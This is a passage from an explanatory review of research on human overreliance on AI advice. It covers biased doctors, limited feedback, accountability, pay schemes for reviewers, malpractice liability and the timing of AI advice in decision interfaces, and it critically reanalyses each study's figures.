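In both experiments, doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label and, after seeing 60 outcomes, still thought it worked better for them. This would have harmed patients in the first experiment, where the average doctor withheld a working drug from 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. About seven more of them would have recovered with it. In the second experiment, doctors also failed to notice that the drug did nothing. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, so medical training seems to have given little protection.

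The doctors learned so little from the outcomes partly because no single patient could prove the AI wrong. Three in ten patients given the drug did not recover, whatever their label. The students in Jones and colleagues' study saw the right answer after each conversation, but these doctors had to compare recovery rates across many patients. Their own treatment choices also affected the outcomes they saw. The next table shows roughly what the average doctor would have seen, calculated from the recovery rates and how often doctors gave the drug.

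| | Given the drug | Recovered with it | Not given the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Experiment 2, "less sensitive" | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

In the first experiment, about five more patients recovered in the "highly sensitive" group, only because doctors had given that group the drug more often. The difference seemed to confirm the label. In the second experiment, equal numbers recovered in the two groups, but twice as many "highly sensitive" patients recovered after taking the drug. A doctor who remembered only the successes would have concluded that the AI was right.

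Doctors also seem to have paid little attention to patients who didn't get the drug. Recovery without it was 20% in the first experiment and 70% in the second, so the drug was effective in the first and useless in the second, yet doctors rated it almost the same. For "highly sensitive" patients, both ratings were close to 70, the percentage who recovered on the drug. Some doctors may have been rating how often patients on the drug recovered rather than how much it helped, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

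Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias leads people to accept the label, and confirmation bias leads them to use the drug where they expect it to work. They would then develop a *causal illusion*, overestimating the effect of a treatment because treatment and recovery often occur together. Doctors who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that giving the drug more often changed their ratings.

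The doctors' trust in the labels is easier to defend than their belief that the useless drug worked. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more between the recovery rates about a third of the time, so sixty patients were too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. The instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues accept that following it may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease. But when 70% of patients recover untreated, no drug can raise recovery by more than 30 points, and the average ratings in the second experiment were well above that.

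The experiments had no comparison group with labels from another source, so they can't show that the AI itself made the difference. The 2025 participants made the same mistakes with labels not attributed to AI, which suggests that any official-looking classification might mislead people in this way. Doctors in a real clinic would also know more about the disease and the patient.

A display that kept a running count of recoveries by label and treatment would spare doctors the arithmetic. Biswas and colleagues also suggest testing cumulative summaries when individual outcomes don't change people's beliefs. But a summary can only count the outcomes of treatments that patients actually received. The average doctor in the first experiment saw only three "highly sensitive" patients go without the drug, which gave almost no basis for judging how that group would do untreated.

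### Late, missing and rare outcomes

Outside experiments, people often get much worse feedback than these doctors did. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors. It may take years to learn whether financial or career advice was right, and a failed job application can have many causes. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. Decisions can also limit which outcomes people see. A bank, for example, learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have.

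More accurate systems also give their users fewer errors to learn from. Someone using a system that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases. A system that is right 95% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 50 cases without an error, compared with 61% for the 99% system. A perfect run of 50 is therefore weak evidence about which system someone has, although one makes five times as many errors as the other. Learning which kinds of case the AI gets wrong takes longer still, because a person has to see several errors of the same kind.

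*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes three randomised experiments. When people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. The influence of agreement changed once they saw how well the model performed overall.

Agreement is a sensible guide for people who know the subject. If a person is right with probability *p* and an AI with probability *a* on a yes-or-no question, and they make mistakes independently, then:

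chance that they agree = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 95%-accurate AI in 86% of cases but with a 60%-accurate one in only 58%, so the expert can tell from the rate of agreement which AI is better. Someone who is right half the time will agree with any AI in 50% of cases, so they can't use agreement to judge its accuracy. Agreement is therefore least useful to the people who most need help. It can also mislead experts if they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

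Jones and colleagues' students were right on about 49% of the original questions, so they could have learned little from whether the chatbot agreed with them. When they felt sure of their answer, they could sometimes spot its errors. In the first conversation, before the chatbot had any record, it won 84% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. When students were unsure, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it was wrong. Confidence in an AI may not be a good guide either. In an experiment in which people wrote plans with or without AI advice, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no relationship between people's confidence in the AI and their own accuracy.

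### The person's own accuracy

People can also misuse advice because they misjudge their own performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study in which 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions with help from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After the first set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right with the AI's help. Those who overestimated their score had answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for those who estimated it correctly and 72% for those who underestimated it. When they disagreed with the AI, the overestimators switched to its answer 32% of the time, while the others did so about half the time.

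The researchers connect this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do. But part of the pattern is arithmetic. People overestimate when their guess is higher than their score, so those with low scores are more likely to be counted as overestimating, whatever they believe about themselves.

Between the two sets, about half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, while the underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made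 the underestimators overconfident, or less willing to rely on the AI after seeing its mistakes.

Luck is a simpler explanation. People who do better than they expected on only six questions have often been lucky, so their scores would tend to fall on the next set even without a tutorial. Likewise, the overestimators' scores would tend to rise. Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't is a fairer test, and it showed no clear effect on accuracy or reliance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that correcting people's view of themselves improves their decisions. Participants were also asked about their accuracy with the AI's help, but the choice between following the AI and deciding alone depends on how accurate they would be without it.

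### Practising with failures

People who have never seen an AI fail may not look for failures, but seeing one can make them rely too little on a good system. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid was too unreliable to justify them, so explaining failures can also cause overreliance.

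Training can also aim to change how people check advice instead of how much they trust it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some only heard that the aid could fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still incompletely. This fits Goddard's review, which found clearer evidence that training reduces complacency than that it reduces automation bias.

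It may help more to teach people where the AI fails. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju describe an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues gave people a short lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data. The lesson reduced overreliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. Unlike a general warning, such a lesson gives people a reason to doubt some of the advice and keep following the rest.

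Designers also have to decide how many failures to include. In He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's tutorial, the AI was wrong on half the questions, but in the main task it was wrong on a third, so participants could have underestimated it. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling people that practice cases contain more errors than usual. An obvious fault seemed to keep the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study alert only briefly, so the effect of one training session may also fade, and people may need to keep seeing failures during their normal work.

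## Accountability, incentives and liability

Feedback can show people how often an AI is wrong, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for its mistakes. Dell'Acqua's hypothetical recruiter knew exactly how accurate the AI was and still checked less as it improved, because the recruiter lost too little from mistakes to justify the effort. Employers and courts can give people more reason to check by making them justify their decisions, paying them for accuracy or holding them liable for harm.

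### Having to justify a decision

People are accountable when they have to explain and justify a decision to someone else. Accountability increases the penalty for a mistake. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the user accepted advice with at least 75% confidence when the penalty for a mistake was one point. If the prospect of explaining a mistake raised the penalty to four points, the user would require at least 90% confidence. People who expect questions may also gather more evidence before they decide, since "the AI recommended it" is a weak answer.

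A hospital can hold radiologists accountable for outcomes, by counting the cancers they miss, or for process, by asking how they examined a scan and why they accepted or overruled the AI. Questions about process matter most when the AI is very accurate, because a radiologist can then have an excellent record without ever looking at the scans. *Check the box!* (2023) cites older research which found that people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the result.

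Accountability is meant to reduce errors caused by over-reliance on decision aids, and these errors can be frequent. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.9 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always right. Even so, the aid raised the number of correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100.

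In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on accountability and automation bias, which used a flight simulation. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more often and made fewer errors of omission and commission. Both kinds of accountability encouraged participants to be accurate, whereas holding radiologists to a quota of scans per hour would encourage them to check less.

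The effect was harder to produce in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots answer for their decisions every day, so being held accountable by an experimenter may add little.

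*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable. Because both aids made frequent errors, the experiment doesn't show whether accountability also keeps people checking a system that almost never fails.

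*Check the box!* reports a test with newer software. Ninety-three people, most of them students, used a dashboard that rated job applicants. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings, and participants could find them only by opening an applicant's details. One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors. A third read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

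| | Detailed pages opened (task 1 / task 2) | Right applicants chosen out of 5 (task 1 / task 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 / 8.4 | 4.10 / 4.46 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 / 14.8 | 4.39 / 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 / 9.9 | 4.16 / 4.19 |

The warning made people look further into the applications. The message about responsibility made no clear difference, although people who received it reported feeling more responsible. Neither message led to better choices, but participants in every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. The experiment was also small, so the true effect of the responsibility message in the first task could have been anywhere from four fewer pages to eight more, a range that includes the effect of the warning.

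The researchers suggest that the message failed because it made people responsible for the outcome rather than the process. This doesn't fit the instructions very well, since they led participants to expect questions about their reasoning. The researchers also suggest, more convincingly, that everyone in an experiment expects to be evaluated, so even the comparison group may have felt accountable. The warning also gave people the useful information that there might be errors to find.

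### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

Payment is easier to study than accountability because it is a definite amount. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the more reliable an AI is, the more it costs to pay someone to check it properly. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

The reason is that an employer usually can't see how carefully someone checks, and so has to pay for results. Suppose a reviewer receives a bonus for every document that is correct in the end. Checking a document costs the reviewer some effort, and it changes the result only if the AI has made a mistake and the reviewer catches it:

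expected gain from checking = AI's error rate × chance of catching an error × bonus

The reviewer will check only if this gain is at least as large as the cost of the effort, so:

bonus needed = cost of effort / (AI's error rate × chance of catching an error)

The bonus is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate. The table shows an invented case in which a check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and always catches any error.

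| For 1,000 documents | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed per correct document | $10 | $100 |
| Total bonuses | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| AI errors caught | 100 | 10 |
| Bonuses per error caught | $100 | $10,000 |

The reviewer's effort is worth $1,000 in both columns. Almost all of the money is for documents the AI got right, and a reviewer who never checked would receive the bonus for those too.

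Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that every payment scheme based only on accuracy has this problem. Even spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score require pay that grows without limit as errors become rarer. But the tenfold increase in the table applies to simple bonuses for each correct answer. For more complicated schemes, they prove only that, if the reviewer doesn't mind risk, pay must grow at least as fast as log(1/error rate). That minimum doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

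The proof also assumes that an employer can't take money away from a reviewer. With a fine of $100 for each wrong document missed, a reviewer who always caught the 1% of documents with errors would never pay the fine and would need only $1 per document for the effort. Few employees would accept such a contract, though a doctor who can be sued works under something similar.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three ways a rational employer might respond: delay adopting the better AI, let it work alone and accept an occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the example, suppose all ten of the better AI's errors fall within 100 documents that reviewers can recognise as difficult. The error rate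 among those documents is 10%, so a $10 bonus is enough, and the employer can catch all ten errors for $1,000 instead of $100,000.

Yin, Su and Li propose that employers plant errors by replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of cases, and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of documents contain a planted error and each correction earns $20, checking a document is worth $1 on average to the reviewer, which just covers the effort. The bonuses for 1,000 documents come to about $1,000 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. Because the employer already knows the right answers, a planted error that a reviewer misses need not cause harm. *Check the box!* also suggests planting errors and telling people about the ones they overlook.

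Planted errors work only if reviewers can't recognise them without doing the check. Yin, Su and Li suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past, which look natural but may be scarce. They tested the method on survey and protein data with simulated workers who respond perfectly to incentives, so it is unknown how real reviewers would behave. Like failures in training, planted errors can also make people underestimate the AI. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors in another 5% of cases, more than 80% of the errors reviewers see are planted.

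### Paying for independent judgment

Another approach is to pay people extra when they solve a case themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, added such a bonus to Bansal and colleagues' model. The bonus that makes up for the effort of solving a case is:

bonus for a right answer = cost of effort / the person's own accuracy

Someone who is right 80% of the time and spends $1 of effort on each case needs a bonus of $1.25. With that bonus, they will follow the AI exactly when it is more likely to be right than they are.

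Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the picture themselves. A third of them earned 6 pence per right answer. Another third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved the picture themselves. The rest earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 pence if they had solved the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Participants in each group could earn at most £1.80.

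| | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Pictures finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The general and targeted bonuses both made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report that the drop in accuracy with the general bonus and the rise with the targeted one were both statistically significant. That is doubtful because a difference of one percentage point between groups of 60 people could easily be chance, and their test seems to have treated the groups as much larger than they were. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, and multiplying their accuracy by the number of pictures they finished suggests they got about one fewer right than people with no bonus.

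The better evidence for the targeted bonus comes from pictures on which people usually outperform the AI, where the extra effort should help. Accuracy on these pictures was 57.3% with the targeted bonus and 49.9% with no bonus, although the result needs repeating with more people.

The experiment also showed that people can easily collect a bonus for independence while still relying on the AI. With the general bonus, participants chose to solve the picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these cases must be honest agreement, since people who solve more pictures will also agree with the AI more often. But several participants said they had done it for the money.

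### When a doctor overrules the AI

Malpractice liability can cost a doctor far more than a lost bonus. A doctor who overrules an AI may also look worse in court if the AI turns out to have been right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) describes experiments on this by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues.

The main experiment appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what jurors read about AI.

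| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a lawsuit over a missed lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that knowing the error rate corrects this.

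Jurors also cared about process. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist's error and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions of the case. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result.

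These attitudes give doctors a reason to act on an AI's warnings even when the warnings are poor. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that look normal to a radiologist. With a good AI, 20 of those patients have a bleed, and with a bad one only two do. If the radiologist always overrules the AI, each missed bleed could lead to a lawsuit that the patient will probably win. If the radiologist always orders more tests, no bleeds are missed, and the unnecessary tests do the radiologist little harm. Ordering the tests is therefore safer for the radiologist with either AI, although with the bad one 98 of the 100 patients have unnecessary tests.

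Doctors already had a reason to order unnecessary tests before AI, since 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI. A correct warning from the AI makes the doctor about 30% more likely to lose. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI has missed is still safer reporting it, so doctors have a stronger legal incentive to follow the AI's alarms than its reassurance.

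Results differ for advice about treatment. In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an AI advised a doctor on a drug dose for a patient with ovarian cancer, recommending either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. US adults then rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts, not jurors, have the most influence.

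| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. In the United States, the gap was 1.9 points in 2020 but only 0.7 in 2023. More surprisingly, no group gave clear credit to a doctor who rejected advice to give five times the normal dose and provided standard care instead. In 2020, Americans even rated this doctor slightly less reasonable than one who accepted the advice.

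Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI. Their results are less reassuring about whether doctors will rely on it appropriately. No group clearly preferred a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to one who accepted it, even when the AI advised departing from standard care, so a doctor worried about a lawsuit has little to gain by overruling it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a similar point about managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Accountability often makes people work harder, but it can lead to worse decisions when they try to guess what a third party would prefer.

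Real trials may turn out differently. The participants read short descriptions and answered without hearing experts from both sides or discussing the case with one another. Most real malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury. The experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors behave, so they don't test Bernstein's reasonable worry that doctors will respond with unnecessary scans.

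### Blame without control

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

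A lawsuit can settle who pays for errors, but the threat of one won't help a radiologist catch more of them if the radiologist has one minute for each scan, doesn't know the AI's error rate and needs a manager's permission to overrule it. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish data on how well their products perform.

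But removing liability from users also removes a reason to check. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this trade-off mathematically. In a simplified version, an architect would earn $20,000 from a design that has a 20% chance of a flaw causing $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $40,000, so the architect should go ahead only with good evidence that the design is safe. An AI approves the design, but it hallucinates 10% of the time, and its approval is then no better than a coin toss. The architect can check the AI's work, with a 50% chance of noticing a hallucination.

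After an approval, there is a 6.5% chance that the AI was hallucinating. An architect who notices this would drop the design and avoid an expected net loss of $20,000. An architect who is liable for the damage therefore gains about $650 on average from checking (6.5% × 50% × $20,000) and will check if it costs less than that. If the developer is liable instead, and the architect has no reputation to protect, the architect gains nothing from checking, but the developer has a reason to make the AI more accurate.

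De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable can be the better rule only if it leads the user to check the AI's output. If the AI hallucinates 1% of the time, checking is worth only about $63 to the architect. Once an AI is accurate enough to use without checking, they find it better to make the developer liable. Their model supports part of Elish's objection, because it gives no reason to blame users who can't usefully check.

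Where checking is still worthwhile, employers can address much of the objection. A hospital can tell radiologists how often the AI is wrong, let them overrule it without permission, and give them time to reread a scan when they disagree with the AI. The mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had read the scan twice, so a second reading could protect radiologists in court as well as give them a better chance of catching the error. But rereading takes time, so a hospital that bought the AI to let each radiologist read more scans would lose some of that gain.

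## When the advice is shown

Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. A designer can build that order into a system or choose another one. There are five main options:

| Timing | What the person does |
|---|---|
| From the start | Sees the case and the advice together |
| After a first answer | Records an answer, sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer |
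| After a delay | Studies the case alone for a fixed time before the advice appears |
| On request | Sees the advice only after asking for it |
| As a check | Finishes the decision and hears from the AI only if it disagrees |

An advice-first system shows people the advice from the start, while a judgement-first system shows it only after they commit to an answer. Many experiments collect this first answer only to measure reliance, but it can also be a permanent part of the design.

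Required first answers and delays are examples of *cognitive forcing*, the use of interface steps that make people think before they accept advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

### Anchoring and commitment

Early advice can act as an anchor, because people tend to start from the first piece of information they receive and adjust too little. It can also narrow the search for evidence. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at an X-ray may look for signs of pneumonia, find them and miss a broken rib.

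In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists moved about halfway from their own earlier estimates to the AI's, with an average weight of advice of 0.51. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since averaging is the best policy when two independent estimates are equally accurate. It is harmful when pathologists move just as far toward an AI estimate that is badly wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice protects some information from the AI's influence, but it also gives the person an answer to defend. Changing that answer means reopening a finished task and admitting a mistake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) cites research in which people regretted reversing a decision even though reversals improved their results.

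People don't always stick to their first answers, though. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice from an AI or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. The final forecasts gave the advice a weight between 0.55 and 0.65. This calculation counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast. Averaging across participants gives lower weights, such as 0.44 for the human expert, which is still a large shift. Adjusting a number may be easier than reversing a yes or a no, because people can move partway without abandoning their first answer.

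### What an independent first answer is worth

Suppose a clinician gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 70% of the time, an AI gets it right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 56% | 14% |
| Clinician wrong | 24% | 6% |

The AI and the clinician agree in 62% of cases, and the diagnosis they agree on is right 90% of the time. In the other 38% they disagree, so one of them must be wrong. If the clinician has time to recheck only some patients, these are the ones to choose, because in every 100 cases they include 14 of the AI's 20 errors and 24 of the clinician's 30.

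A clinician who disagrees with the AI can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is right. Always keeping the first answer gives 70% accuracy, and always switching to the AI's answer gives 80%. To do better than the AI, the clinician has to settle more than 63% of the disagreements correctly, perhaps by ordering a test or asking a colleague. Settling 80% of them correctly would give a joint accuracy of 86%.

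Comparing the clinician's first answer with the AI's is less informative if the clinician has copied the AI. Suppose the clinician sees the advice from the start and adopts it in half of all cases. Disagreements then fall from 38% to 19%, and they expose only seven of the AI's 20 errors. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because the shared diagnosis is now right only 84% of the time.

Disagreement is also a weaker signal of AI error if the clinician and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. If both were wrong in 12% of cases instead of 6%, disagreements would expose only eight of the AI's errors, even if the clinician never copied the AI.

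When the AI is more accurate, a disagreement is more likely to mean that the clinician is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same clinician still disagrees with it in 32% of cases, but the AI is right in 89% of those. Comparing the clinician's first answer with the AI's then mainly reveals the clinician's own mistakes. That is useful, but a clinician who treats both answers as equally likely to be right whenever they disagree will be less accurate than the AI alone.

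### Answering before the advice

Many public bodies use advice-first systems. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) modelled the experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* on RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

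In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before they saw the AI's assessment, and half afterwards. In every case, participants also had to confirm or modify the assessment while it was on screen.

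| Right about the third case | Judgement-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI's assessment not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's wrong assessment on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People judged the case much better before they saw the wrong advice. But about a third of those who had been right were no longer right after seeing it, and the remaining gap between the group that judged first and the group that saw the advice first could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, 31.3% of the judgement-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group were right about all three cases in which the AI was wrong.

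Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment adopted the AI's mistake outright, and most of the other wrong decisions must have been ratings of "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure of what they had read more often than it convinced them. The interface may have contributed, because the last screen asked the judgement-first group to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than their own. A screen that showed both answers side by side might have preserved more of the first judgements.

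In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. After seeing the AI's results, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

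The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray, so comparing how often radiologists reported them tests for anchoring. Advice-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Judgement-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%, a much smaller jump. Across all findings with a triangle, the advice-first group reported 71% and the judgement-first group 65%. The groups hardly differed on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

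On the findings that experts most easily agree on, early advice raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91% with early advice and 90% with late advice, compared with 94% for the AI alone. These totals are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. With 19 people, the experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference in either direction.

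The judgement-first radiologists could see when their own answer differed from the AI's, which is what makes a first answer valuable, but they made little use of this. When they reported a finding that the AI had not marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the advice-first group. An interface that collects first answers therefore also needs a procedure for disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons for rejecting a confident AI result on a critical finding, or that a second radiologist could look at it.

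*Changing the means of managerial work*, a hiring experiment by Langer, König and Busch (2020), found no clear evidence that the timing of advice affected performance. In each of five rounds, the 122 participants in Germany, mostly students, listened to short recordings by six job applicants and chose one. Some saw an automated ranking before they listened, some saw it after making a first choice, and some never saw one. Nearly everyone chose well (the average score was 0.94 out of 1), which left little room for improvement. The ranking was also always reliable, so the experiment can't show whether choosing first protects people from bad advice.

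### Waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with two ordinary designs. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw the advice only after answering on their own, after waiting 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, or after clicking a button.

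| Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. From the figures in the table, when the AI was right, people must have found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That loss nearly cancelled the gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't establish whether answering, waiting or asking works best.

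Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were often small enough to be due to chance. The better evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, though that could just mean that people who trust an AI follow its advice.

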